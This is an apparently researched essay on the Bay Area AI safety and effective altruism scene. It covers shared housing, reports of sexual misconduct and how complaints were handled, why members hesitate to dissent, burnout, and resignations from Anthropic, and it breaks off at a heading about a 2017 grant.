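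People keep applying because the contacts can be valuable. Sofie Bukovska, who works for an AI film company, spent a few months at AGI House in 2025 and quickly saw how much it helped her career. She met AI executives and the musician Grimes, and thought she probably wouldn't have met them otherwise. Other houses offer introductions too, but are also meant to save founders time on errands. Solaris, a group of neighbouring apartments in San Francisco for people starting AI companies, has advertised a meal service and a directory for finding housemates.

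The appeal of group living often fades with age. Solaris's founder, Thomas Schulz, told Asterisk at 27 that he no longer enjoyed living with 30 people and had moved in with a few roommates. Jason Benn, who supports group living in San Francisco, thinks shared houses mainly suit people who want to meet dozens or hundreds of new people a year. He has become more interested in an arrangement in which several families own neighboring houses and take down the fences between their gardens, so they can still eat together but live separately.

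## Dating, power and complaints of misconduct

Critics of dating within the AI safety scene often claim both that it leads to more misconduct and that it discourages people from reporting misconduct. Either could be true without the other. Suppose two workplaces each employ 100 women. In one, ten women experience harassment in a year and five complain, while in the other, twenty experience it and two complain. Counting only complaints would make the second workplace look safer, although twice as many women experience harassment there.

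There is fairly good evidence that close ties can make it risky to complain about misconduct, but much weaker evidence that misconduct is more common in the scene than elsewhere. Most of the public information is about effective altruists and rationalists in general, and only some of it is about people who work on AI.

### Dating, polyamory and power

When TIME investigated sexual misconduct in effective altruism in February 2023, it found no current data on how many members were polyamorous. A former EA data scientist guessed that about 30% were, but that guess covers the worldwide movement and is little help in estimating the share in Berkeley.

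Polyamory creates more possible conflicts of interest, as Amber Dawn accepted, but that doesn't mean it creates more abuse. A grantmaker with three partners may have to recuse themselves from three decisions yet treat every partner well, while a monogamous manager can pressure a subordinate. Some EAs who discussed the TIME report thought the risk came from how many people were looking for partners, so a polyamorous group that isn't seeking anyone new would pose the same risk as a married couple. But polyamory allows people in committed relationships to keep asking others out.

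The shortage of women also means that each woman is likely to be asked out more often. TIME cited a 2020 survey in which more than 70% of the movement's members were male. In a group of 70 men and 30 women, if half the men each ask out one woman during a year, the women receive 35 invitations, more than one each. In a group of 50 men and 50 women, the same behaviour produces 25 invitations, one for every two women. If the other men in the first group also ask someone out, because their partners don't mind, the women receive 70. Even if every invitation is polite and some are welcome, women in the first group have to say no far more often.

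Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had moved to San Francisco and volunteered at EA conferences, told TIME that men at informal EA gatherings tried three times in one year to persuade her to join polyamorous groups. She said that when she refused, they shamed or pressured her and described monogamy as less enlightened. In November 2022 she wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women. One commenter called the post bigoted against polyamorous people. She found the responses so upsetting that she took the post down.

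Many of the more serious accounts involve a large gap in age or influence. One woman told TIME that she was still an undergraduate when she began dating a man who had held significant roles at two organisations close to EA. They had met at a conference where he was speaking. Another said that an influential man who steered promising students towards jobs arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She found that she was expected to stay in his home, where he made a sexual remark to her. Staying in a hotel might have helped her, but a rule about how many partners people may have would not have.

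The boards of Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, investigated Owen Cotton-Barratt, a prominent effective altruist. They unanimously found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them were upset by it. He had recused himself from at least one professional matter because of a conflict of interest, but did not seem to acknowledge other conflicts consistently. Before some of the later incidents, Julia Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate. The finding doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows that a private warning, even from someone trusted to give one, may not be enough to stop it.

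### What TIME and Bloomberg reported

Seven women connected to effective altruism told TIME about misconduct that ranged from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Much of it allegedly happened in the Bay Area, and the rest in three other states and abroad. The magazine interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. It checked the women's accounts with other people involved and with people the women had told soon afterwards, and compared them with documents and screenshots from the time. These checks make it unlikely that the women invented their stories later, but a friend who heard about an incident the next day can confirm only what the woman said then, not what happened.

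In March 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek published a report more closely concerned with AI. The magazine interviewed eight women from the overlapping circles of rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and concluded from their accounts that harassment and abuse were distressingly common there. Five women said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Gopalakrishnan and Sonia Joseph, the AI researcher who came to the scene through Yudkowsky's fan fiction, appear in both reports, so together the reports have fewer than fifteen separate witnesses.

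Bloomberg's accounts give more detail about what happens after a complaint. One woman said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her, and that after she confronted him she lost job offers, conference talks and invitations to AI events. Others in the community told her that such allegations slowed progress on AI safety. Angela Pang, who said someone in the community had assaulted her, said that everyone believed her but that this wasn't enough without people who cared a lot about abuse.

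In 2018 two people accused a man who had volunteered and worked at CFAR, the rationalist training organisation in Berkeley, of abusing them during relationships that began when they were 19 and he was about twice their age. A CFAR committee circulated a summary of its investigation into earlier claims against him. The committee largely cleared him and called him an ally aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy. After an outcry, CFAR apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. The committee's praise is strong evidence that CFAR let his usefulness to its mission affect how it judged him.

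Organisations and community members disputed some of the wider conclusions. Wise told TIME that there had certainly been harassment, but asked how anyone could tell an EA problem from a Bay Area problem or a problem of society in general. Her team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Community Health, answered the TIME report almost point by point. The team thought it recognised one of the accused men, whom the Centre had banned from its events almost five years earlier, but it had not heard of two of the other situations.

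Some readers complained that Bloomberg had said too little about how organisations had already dealt with old cases, several of which concerned rationalists more than effective altruists. One woman, who said she had found EA no worse than other communities, was tired of salacious reports getting more attention than good experiences like hers. These are reasonable objections to treating every story as a current and unaddressed problem, but they don't address the complaint that women who came forward had lost work and friends.

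### When housemates judge an accusation

TIME's longest account concerns a Victorian house in San Francisco where AI researchers, rationalists and start-up founders lived together. About a third of the residents were effective altruists. A man and a woman ran the house and had signed the lease. In late 2021 a former girlfriend accused the man of sexual misconduct and took the accusation to his co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. The co-leader told other residents and recommended that he step down. Both women say the residents then turned on the co-leader. The man denied both women's allegations and said his co-leader was using the allegations to control the house.

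The residents discussed what to do in a shared document. One estimated that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, so each resident had a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had. The arithmetic is correct for a house with 31 other residents, but the residents needed to judge one man whom a former partner had accused. A household can't tell from the general rate of offending whether a particular accusation is true. In an invented example where 5 in every 100 men are offenders, and former partners accuse one of those five and one of the 95 innocent men, an accused man has a 50% chance of being an offender, compared with 5% before the accusation. That chance would be higher if false accusations were rarer.

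An effective altruist in the house suggested a mediator, a product manager known in the community for handling such disputes. The female co-leader recalled the mediator saying that the worst possible outcome would be destroying the man's career, and that nobody should ever go to the police. The mediator eventually recommended that both leaders step down, although only the man was accused of sexual misconduct. She told TIME that others had said the female co-leader was using the allegations to seize power. Only the man resigned. The mediator also said that her words had been misrepresented, that she believed the women, and that she often advised against involving the police because it can be retraumatising. Both women filed police reports.

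In another dispute, the same mediator was dating the man whom a woman had accused of sexual coercion. The mediator said she hadn't considered this an official mediation, although she spoke to both sides and recommended that the man see a coach. The woman said friends then began to cut her off, often in similarly worded messages. Whatever happened between the woman and the man, the mediator's relationship with him gave the woman good reason to doubt that the process was fair. In a large city she could have asked for a mediator who knew neither of them, but people in a small circle tend to turn to someone they already trust.

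The women feared retaliation, and many of TIME's sources asked for anonymity because a small number of people and organisations controlled the best jobs. Someone who believes that a complaint will end her career has a reason to keep quiet, even if she has misjudged the risk. Close ties can also help people raise concerns. The former girlfriend knew whom to approach in the house, and the two women could compare their experiences. Coleman expected closure to discipline people in this way. But the other residents had their own ties to the man and to the house, and both women say the residents sided against the person who raised the alarm.

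### Who can act after a party

Suppose a researcher harasses a woman at a party in a private house. His employer can discipline him if its rules cover behaviour outside work. Her employer can support her but has no authority over him. A conference can refuse him a ticket, a funder can reject his next application, and the hosts can stop inviting him. The police can investigate if she reports a crime. But no employer, conference, funder or host can stop another group of friends from inviting him to dinner, where he may meet someone who is hiring.

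Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), written by someone who considered herself part of the community, asked whether the movement could police itself. No one is in charge of much of the movement's social life. The San Francisco house that TIME described hosted EA events but had no formal relationship with the movement. Joseph later compared the Bay Area's hacker houses to fraternity houses backed by billions of dollars but without an HR department or a parent institution. Most group houses lack that money, but they have the same gap in authority, as do commercial houses like AGI House.

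The Community Health team tries to fill part of this gap. According to the Centre's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team listens to people who have experienced harm, talks to those who caused it, warns other groups and keeps some people out of the Centre's events. It has also given HR-style support to some smaller EA organisations. It doesn't provide therapy, run admissions for EA Global or act as the Centre's own HR department. It can only advise the people who run Constellation, Lighthaven or a house in Berkeley.

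Confidentiality also limits how complaints can be handled. *The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) describes a composite case about a man called Steve. Several people raised concerns about his intimidating or pushy behaviour, but none would let Wise identify them to him. She barred him from the Centre's events but couldn't tell him exactly why. Steve had no proper chance to defend himself, and people who noticed his absence might have assumed he had done something worse than he had. If she had ignored the reports, other people at those events would have been at risk.

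One reader thought that Wise had badly understated the harm of acting on one-sided accounts. Wise had acknowledged that restricting people on this basis is unfair if the concerns are false, and said that her understanding sometimes changed a lot once she had heard from the accused. But she didn't want to follow some universities in breaking confidentiality in serious cases, because people would then stop coming to her. Conference bans are more defensible on this kind of evidence than most penalties, since the person keeps their job and home, though they still matter in a field where conferences lead to jobs.

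Wise's summary of the team's 19 cases over twelve months, mostly in 2021, includes almost every possible response. Two people reported for threatening or otherwise concerning behaviour were told to stay away from at least one conference. In another case, a person reported an old sexual assault but was already in a restorative justice programme with the offender and didn't want him identified or excluded. Wise met him and said she would warn others if he violated anyone's boundaries again. In a few cases, she looked into an accusation of abuse and took no action because she concluded that the behaviour wasn't abusive.

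TIME highlighted Wise's statement that the team weighs giving people "a second or third chance". Wise later said she meant people who had made inappropriate comments and received feedback, not people who had committed assault. She also recommended that victims of crime consider going to the police, which is quite different from what the women in San Francisco say the mediator told them.

The team's relationships can complicate how it handles complaints. In a 2021 email that a reader later quoted, Wise said that funders ask for her impressions of people, which made it hard to keep complaints separate from what funders hear. The team has since revised its confidentiality policy. An older page, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What does “community health” mean?*, promised that a staff member with a conflict of interest would try to hand a complaint to a colleague. If the whole institution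 had a conflict, the team would discuss alternatives, such as paying for an outside opinion, with the Centre's leaders or lawyers. Wise and colleagues tell group organisers that the team must now inform the legal team of complaints about the Centre's employees and may have to pass the case to HR. An employee who distrusts the Centre's leadership therefore can't rely on the team as an independent alternative.

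### A complaint inside the Centre for Effective Altruism

In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026), a former employee of the Centre, describes how it handled a complaint she made while organising EA Global. The Centre's office is in Oxford, and the case fell under British law. Her account helps show how a close-knit organisation handles a complaint, but it is not evidence of how common harassment is in Berkeley.

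In November 2024 a colleague whom Fran calls Riley wrote a long document that included complaints about a co-worker. It also contained a sexualised description of a rape that Fran had suffered outside work that summer, speculation about her mental health, and an account of the two times he had asked her out. Riley sent it to HR, the chief executive, his manager and two other colleagues. By the end of the case at least 11 employees had access to it. Zach and Oscar's *Building sustainable momentum* puts the organisation's staff at 42 at the end of 2024 and 66 a year later, so between a sixth and a quarter of the staff could have read it.

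Nobody officially told Fran about the document. A colleague who had received it read parts of it to her and begged her not to let HR know. Fran contacted the Community Health team. She understood that the team had already tried to step in, but that the Centre had told it to stay out of an HR matter. She says that for about nine months the Centre did nothing to protect her. She often skipped lunch or ate in her team's room to avoid Riley.

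In August 2025 Fran made a formal complaint. The Centre's legal team did the interviews, and in October an outside lawyer concluded that the document, which Fran had still not been allowed to see, amounted to harassment. The Centre ordered the two not to have contact but expected them to share an office and invited both to the same events. Staff suggested separate walking routes and mealtimes, and Fran resigned.

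The Centre's small size doesn't fully explain the decision. Fran had asked that Riley stay away from retreats and EA Global for a time. Her job was to run EA Global, and he didn't need to attend it.

She appealed to the board, which appointed a second outside investigator. He found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The Centre told him that its staff were unusually open with their managers. He didn't accept this as a mitigating factor, and found it hard to understand why none of the managers had seen that such personal information was inappropriate. He found no evidence that the managers had recognised the harassment and deliberately ignored it, as Fran herself pointed out to a critic.

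The Centre then quickly began a process that led to Riley's resignation, hired an experienced HR manager and introduced a policy on professional and personal interactions. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, sent Fran an apology that she considered genuine. The Centre also paid her compensation and agreed to a settlement without a confidentiality clause. By then she had told the board that she intended to write publicly, and she says she can't know whether that or the second report changed its mind. An employee who had given up after the first finding would have received much less.

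Robinson apologised again in public and accepted that the Centre, himself included, had made serious mistakes. He explained that staff had concentrated on Riley's complaints about a colleague, which they had to keep confidential and consider without retaliating against him. That may explain the first mistake, but not why nobody separated the complaint from the material about Fran, particularly since Riley had already sent the document to people outside HR. In the comments on *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, one reader thought that HR had been right to show the document to the chief operating officer and the lawyers, who would have to assess it. But they could have assessed it while also protecting Fran.

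Fran doubted the new policy would help. Riley had sent the document to several of the people staff were supposed to contact about harassment, and the Centre had already updated its rules after mishandling an earlier case. Fran had more hope for the new HR manager. Robinson also thought ordinary training wouldn't be enough, and wanted staff to take more responsibility for acting on what they saw.

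How much closeness contributed is less clear than some readers assumed. Fran blamed cowardice, sexism and deference to leaders, all of which could also occur in an office of strangers. Her own team members were very open with one another, and she felt safe with them. She learned about the document only because a colleague broke the rules to tell her. But the habit of sharing personal matters with managers may have made Riley's document seem less alarming than it should have. The response may also discourage future complaints. One commenter claimed to know of similar or worse incidents elsewhere in EA and AI safety, but no longer planned to report them to the Centre.

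### Why the reports don't give a rate

Journalists look for people with something to report, and they don't know how many they have missed. One EA Forum commenter compared the published accounts to the tip of an iceberg, arguing that many victims tell nobody or only a therapist, others don't want to relive the experience in an interview, and news organisations can't afford to search indefinitely. But another commenter warned that a large enough group will contain several terrible stories even if its members behave better than average, so a collection of true stories can make any such group look bad.

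Both arguments are correct, and a rough calculation shows why the number of accounts is weak evidence of how common such experiences were. More than 6,000 people attended EA Global conferences in 2022. If 30% were women, that makes about 1,800. Suppose TIME's seven women all came from this group. If reporters found half of the women with similar experiences, there were 14 such women, or less than 1% of the group. If they found one in fifty, there were 350, or 19%. The reports don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, and the real group is harder to define because the accounts cover many years.

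Complaint records don't provide a rate either. Wise told TIME she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years. The cases she summarised for 2021 included someone who appeared to have exaggerated their accomplishments and a funder's worry about its reputation, so the total isn't a count of sexual harassment. She thought EA was not very different from other communities, but she based this on the number of problems she had heard about and on conversations with members who disagreed. A low total may only mean that people found it hard to complain.

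In February 2023 the Centre announced a project on the experiences of women and of non-binary and trans people in EA, in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* (Low, Oak and Grabowski 2023). The project team later said that it had studied existing data, done new interviews and shared recommendations with EA organisations and groups, but that bureaucratic reasons had kept its write-up off the EA Forum. In December 2023 *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss 2023) invited members to take a survey on the movement and a separate one on sexual harassment and gender that the Community Health team had requested.

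Economists have faced a similar problem, since much of their professional life takes place at conferences and dinners outside their departments. In one survey of economists in Europe, 20% of women reported unwanted romantic or sexual attention, and 3% said that another economist had sexually assaulted them. The survey asked about other economists, not only colleagues at the same employer. This would be a good approach for AI safety too, because it would include a funder at a party or a researcher in a group house. But the 20% is not comparable to the number of women in a magazine article. Even within the survey, results varied by region, and only 5% of respondents in the Nordic countries reported sexual harassment.

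To study harassment in the Bay Area scene well, researchers would first have to decide whom to count. They could draw a random sample from staff lists, fellowship records and event registrations, and they should include people who have left, since some may have left because of harassment. They would ask about specific acts within a set period, because people disagree about what counts as harassment. They would also need to put the same questions to a comparison group, such as AI researchers of similar ages in the same cities who don't belong to the scene.

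The response rate would matter a great deal. If researchers invited 1,000 women and 300 replied, 60 of whom reported unwanted attention, the rate among respondents would be 20%. The rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 700 had experienced it, to 76%, if all of them had. Outside researchers might get more replies than an organisation that also hires people and runs conferences, especially if they promised to publish the results whatever they found.

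Researchers studying dating and power would have to ask who was involved, whether one person had influence over the other's job, grant or housing, and whether they had met through work. They could then compare rates among people with many overlapping ties and people with few. They should also ask those who had experienced misconduct whether they told anyone with the power to act, and what happened next. If a scene turned out to have an ordinary amount of harassment but an unusually low rate of reporting, a better complaints process would do more good than discouraging dating.

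## What it costs to disagree or leave

People in a close-knit scene may hesitate to voice disagreement as well as to report misconduct. A researcher may think that her employer's main project is useless, that a funder backs the wrong people, or that effective altruism does more harm than good. If her boss, housemates and friends are all part of the circle she wants to criticise, she could lose a lot by saying so.

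In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. The threat of leaving gives a complaint force. If a researcher could easily find another job, her manager knows that ignoring her may mean losing her. When leaving would be hard for her, the manager can listen politely and do nothing, so her complaint carries less weight even if nobody punishes her for making it.

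Dissent can also be weaker when leaving is very easy. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers who would have complained most loudly were the first to switch. An AI safety organisation could keep making the same mistakes if its sharpest critics always left within months. Loyalty can lead such people to stay and argue, but Hirschman thought their arguments worked best when leaving remained a real possibility.

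He also saw that people can't fully leave an organisation whose actions affect everyone. A passenger who stops using a bad railway escapes its problems, but a researcher who quits an AI company because she thinks its work might kill everyone is in as much danger as before, so she has a reason to keep arguing after leaving.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that criticising a colleague's project carries a 10% chance of a complete breach with the people involved. The critic values her job at 10 units, her room at 4 and her friendships at 8. If she keeps work, home and friends in separate circles, she would lose only her job in a breach, so her expected loss from speaking up is 1 unit. If all three belong to one circle, she could lose all 22 units, which raises her expected loss to as much as 2.2 units.

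| Situation | Job | Room | Friends | Total loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate circles | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| One circle, all friends lost | 10 | 4 | 8 | 22 | 2.2 |
| One circle, a quarter of the friendship value lost | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 1.6 |

Someone who thinks speaking up is worth 2 units will do it if her social circles are separate. With overlapping circles, she will do it if she expects most of her friends to stay, but not if she expects to lose them all. So she may keep quiet because she has misjudged friends who would have stood by her.

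The chance of a breach may also differ between overlapping and separate circles. Friends may take criticism better than strangers do, and Amber Dawn, who wrote the "mild defence" of closeness, said she could be more honest with clients who were friends. But if a breach would mean a loss of 22 units, friendship would have to reduce its probability from 10% to below about 4.5% for speaking up to carry a smaller expected loss than it does with separate circles. The probability could also rise in a group where everyone knows everyone, because an annoyed colleague can quickly turn others against the critic.

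### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

Several of the anonymous accounts that a visitor gathered in Berkeley in 2023 describe weighing the social consequences of disagreeing or leaving. In one, Fang wanted to ask directly whether EA was bad and whether work on AI alignment had so far done more harm than good. Most of his friends and colleagues were EAs, and he feared that if he decided his calling lay elsewhere, they would stay only superficially in touch and he would have to start over. He disliked that he flinched from the question. He was trying to make friends outside EA and expected the question to stay hard until he had some.

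Fang found it hard even to think about the question because he might lose his friends. Nobody had threatened him, and he hadn't yet said anything that might offend anyone. Even an organisation that invites criticism and never punishes it would not hear from him, because he hadn't allowed himself to reach a conclusion.

Jupiter avoided talking about how EAs' romantic, social and professional ties could lead to nepotism, although he thought the subject might be crucial. He expected it to spoil the mood, and he worried that he might have missed an obvious argument and look foolish, or that he might be talking to someone involved. Most people avoid awkward subjects at parties, but overlapping ties make this one harder to discuss in general terms, because a remark about managers who hire their partners may describe another guest.

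Othello thought the effects of his friend Cassio's work at an AI company could be anything from insignificant to the end of civilisation, but he wasn't sure enough to risk the friendship by telling him. Another speaker, Taurus, had doubts about Anthropic's cloud computing deal with Google. He didn't mention them to friends at Anthropic, in case they wondered whether he was on the same team. He also thought he might apply for a job there.

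After Thurio left a job at an AI organisation, people asked him about it, and he softened "management was terrible" into mild remarks about the leadership. He didn't want to exaggerate, but he also doubted that he could find equally important work outside EA, and he called AI alignment a tiny village in which he couldn't risk damaging relationships. The people who asked him may have been deciding whether to work there, so his caution could have deprived them of useful information.

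Months later, when the accounts came out, Fang and Jupiter still held the same views, and Othello felt more strongly than before. Thurio had become less sure of his views. Taurus was less worried about his friends' reactions but as cautious as ever with more distant acquaintances. Perhaps people come to trust that close friends will forgive them. There were too few speakers to conclude much from these changes.

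Some people kept quiet for reasons that had little to do with fear of punishment. Seyton avoided criticising other people's alignment research mainly because he expected long, tedious and fruitless arguments. William rejected the transhumanist future that many in Berkeley seemed to want, but he had no alternative to offer and didn't want to distract people from more urgent dangers. Having savings and friends outside the scene would not have made either of them much more likely to speak up.

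A coach helped Amber Dawn get past her feeling of being locked in to EA by pointing out that her friendships had become much deeper than the EA connection that began them. She realised that most of her EA friends wouldn't disown her if she came to disagree with the movement. In the illustrative calculation, this is like moving from the second row to the third. She hadn't tested her conclusion by leaving, and as a freelancer in London she was in a different position from a fellow living in a Berkeley group house. But her example suggests that some people overestimate how much they would lose by disagreeing, and that asking their friends could help.

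### Burnout and thoughts of leaving

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, and his team surveyed about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other high-impact causes. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, reports that 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Just over half (52%) said their psychological difficulties had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. Few seemed to have clinical anxiety or depression. More often they could still function but struggled to rest and to keep limits on their work.

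These figures don't measure how many AI safety researchers in Berkeley are unhappy. Clearer Thinking openly invited people to answer questions about the psychological challenges of high-impact work, and those who had experienced such challenges were probably more likely to respond. It also accepted people from other fields, such as climate change and global health, and people who had left high-impact work. The 45% includes people who had only thought about working less, so fewer had considered leaving altogether.

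People in other high-pressure careers have similar complaints. In an EA Forum discussion of the survey, one commenter compared the results with studies of early-career academics. In one of those studies, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The questions differ, so the figures don't show which group is worse off, but they are a reason not to attribute all the strain to fear of extinction or to living and working among the same people.

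Insecure jobs also came up in the same discussion. Of 647 people who had completed at least one of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point. Someone who has to apply for a new position every few months keeps needing recommendations. Employers in the field rely heavily on endorsements from people they trust, so a junior researcher risks more by annoying a mentor than a colleague with a permanent job does.

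Living in one circle seems to make it harder to stop thinking about work. One resident at the Generator Residency in summer 2026 arrived well connected in AI safety and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. The resident burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and also gave up some existing AI safety work. Another participant, who described the case, thought workload alone couldn't explain the burnout. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and being surrounded by the same subject at lunch, at home and at evening events made that harder.

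A manager with long experience in the field suggested instead that people who believe their work reduces the risk of extinction can always find a reason to keep going. That problem would also affect someone living alone in another city. Both explanations may be right, but the remedies differ. Living with people from another profession might help with the first problem but do little for the second.

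### Arguments in public

Despite the silence in the Berkeley accounts, people in the scene also criticise its most powerful institutions openly and at length. On the EA Forum, one critic accused Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly abandoning safety commitments and urged employees to treat the company like any other racing to build AI. Another writer said people couldn't trust Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, to do a good job on AI safety.

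Readers also disputed such posts in public. One agreed that somebody should collect the evidence against Anthropic, but thought the critic was trying to lower trust in the company more than to understand it, since a company's leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. Someone who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied to another critical essay that many of its factual claims were wrong. The employee had written down lines that the company must not cross and promised to quit if it crossed any. A promise like this gives an employee's complaints more weight, especially if the managers know the lines.

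Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also answered critics himself. In October 2026, after the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic was. He also complained about its huge deals for computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied at length, listing costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that he was delighted Amodei had responded in such detail, though he disagreed with parts of the reply and doubted that the bill was better than nothing.

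These exchanges are good evidence that the scene tolerates a lot of argument, but weaker evidence that everyone in it can disagree without much risk. A policy advocate who criticises an AI company in public is doing part of his job, and a well-known blogger doesn't need a reference from his mentor. People like Taurus and Thurio don't appear in the public record under their own names, so readers see only the critics who decided that speaking was worth the risk.

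### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly criticised AI companies when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that they were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had received over 115 million views. Within days, the leaders of rival AI companies agreed that it was time to slow down.

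Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left after four months, because staff could not keep any until they had worked there for six. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which made his warning more credible. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Someone with no savings, or with years of unvested shares, would have found it harder to leave.

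The friends and safety advocates Coxon had asked for advice quickly spread his warning, with help from researchers at nonprofits, some of whose funders have ties to effective altruism. Opponents of AI regulation described the resignation as part of a coordinated plot. If he made up his mind before consulting anyone, as he says, the network helped him reach a huge audience but did not recruit him. Coxon also rejected the label "whistleblower" because he thought he was only repeating in public what AI researchers said to one another in private. He told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals.

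While Coxon was at OpenAI, one of his friends did what Othello couldn't bring himself to do and tried to persuade Coxon to give up pretraining because the work could be dangerous for the world. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Coxon carried on with it, though the conversation may have been one of many influences on what he did later. Hindustan Times still describes the person as a friend, so the conversation evidently did not end the friendship.

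Joe Benton, who had been on the British mathematics team with Coxon at school, had similar worries but kept working in the field. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, which tests AI models, and later posted that humanity might not survive the race to build machines much smarter than people. At Anthropic, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Most employers are much less friendly to someone who publicly accuses them of endangering the world, and Amodei's response probably made it easier for others at Anthropic to speak.

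### Two other departures from Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left the company and wrote to his colleagues about how hard it was to live by one's values. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him as saying that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He included himself and society at large in the criticism.

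Sharma shared the letter on Twitter and then went to work for his last day. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he says he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly before a quiet period and hadn't expected invitations from podcasts and news programmes. People who criticise an AI company can't control how large their audience will be, which may deter someone who would be happy to explain their reasons to 50 colleagues.

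Ivan Vendrov left Anthropic in April 2023 and published *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* in October 2026. Vendrov (2026) warns that he held a junior role, kept few notes and remembers the emotional moments best. He joined partly because a co-founder, chatting with him after lunch, impressed him by saying that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely. A recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. He may have been free to refuse, but the question can't have been easy for someone who wanted to seem committed.

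Within weeks, one Anthropic employee began to doubt that the company was working on what mattered. It was developing products such as automated customer support to pay for larger models, and he wasn't convinced that its approach to safety would keep working as those models improved. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* quotes him as saying he couldn't "win any of the arguments". He decided to work harder and find better evidence, and he also wrote in his journal that he did not feel safe there. He resigned after about eight months, before any of his shares vested.

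Money seems to have had little to do with how long Vendrov stayed. A friend was impressed that he hadn't waited for his shares, but Vendrov said he had been too preoccupied to think about them. He remembered that his colleagues were brilliant and that leaders could be receptive to criticism. But the people around him were also committed and confident, and he found it hard to trust his own judgement when he couldn't out-argue them. Hirschman's theory doesn't capture this problem well, because it begins with someone who already knows they are dissatisfied. Friends outside the company might have helped Vendrov, even if they knew less about AI, by taking his doubts seriously before he had proved them.

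Vendrov now works at Midjourney, which makes AI image generators. He returned to the Bay Area in 2026 but left after two weeks. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) writes that the mixture of fear and greed that had paralysed him at Anthropic was now everywhere in the region, along with gossip about funding and inner circles. He was describing the AI boom as a whole, not the safety scene specifically. He published both essays three and a half years after resigning, by then outside the region, and hoped that former colleagues would add their own accounts.

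### Disagreeing with the companies and disagreeing with the scene

The network probably makes it easier to criticise AI companies. Someone who leaves a company with a warning about extinction is saying what many people in the scene already believe, and those people can offer sympathy, publicity and sometimes another job. In the same invented units as before, a researcher who gives up a job worth 10 but finds a safety job worth 7 loses only 3 and keeps her room and her friends. If she instead breaks with the scene and nobody there helps her find work, she could lose between 16 and 22.

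Coxon's case supports this idea less than it first appears to. He wasn't a major figure in the safety community, so he risked less of his social life than a long-standing member would have. He also made up his mind before he asked for help, though he had noticed earlier departures from OpenAI's safety team and may have guessed that people would support him. Benton's move to METR is a clearer example of the network making it easier to leave a company, because he could stay in the same field.

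The companies are also partly inside the network, since many members of the scene work at Anthropic or have friends who do. Taurus thought that criticising Anthropic might make his friends there question his loyalty. A researcher who lives with three Anthropic employees may find it easier to condemn OpenAI than Anthropic.

There is less evidence about people who turn against the scene itself. Fang expected his friends to drift away and Amber Dawn expected most of hers to stay, but neither had left the scene. Members have publicly attacked leading institutions such as Anthropic and Open Philanthropy without leaving. However, many of those critics share the scene's central belief that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and abandoning that belief would be a harder test of other members' tolerance.

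Someone who stops believing that AI is dangerous might lose friends but would have plenty of employers to choose from, since most of the AI industry would not mind. Someone who still believes in the danger but has lost faith in the scene's leaders may be in a harder position, because they want to keep doing the same work and few organisations outside the scene do it. They may also need money from the people they have criticised, or from those people's friends.

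## Friends, spouses and housemates as funders and overseers

Private donors can give money to their friends without wronging anyone, but foundations that consider applications, directors who supervise companies, and evaluators that test AI models make judgements that other people rely on and usually can't check. Those people have reason to doubt a judgement if whoever made it is married to, or lives with, someone at the organisation in question.

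The best-documented example is a San Francisco group house whose residents later held senior positions at OpenAI, Anthropic and a major funder of AI safety.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

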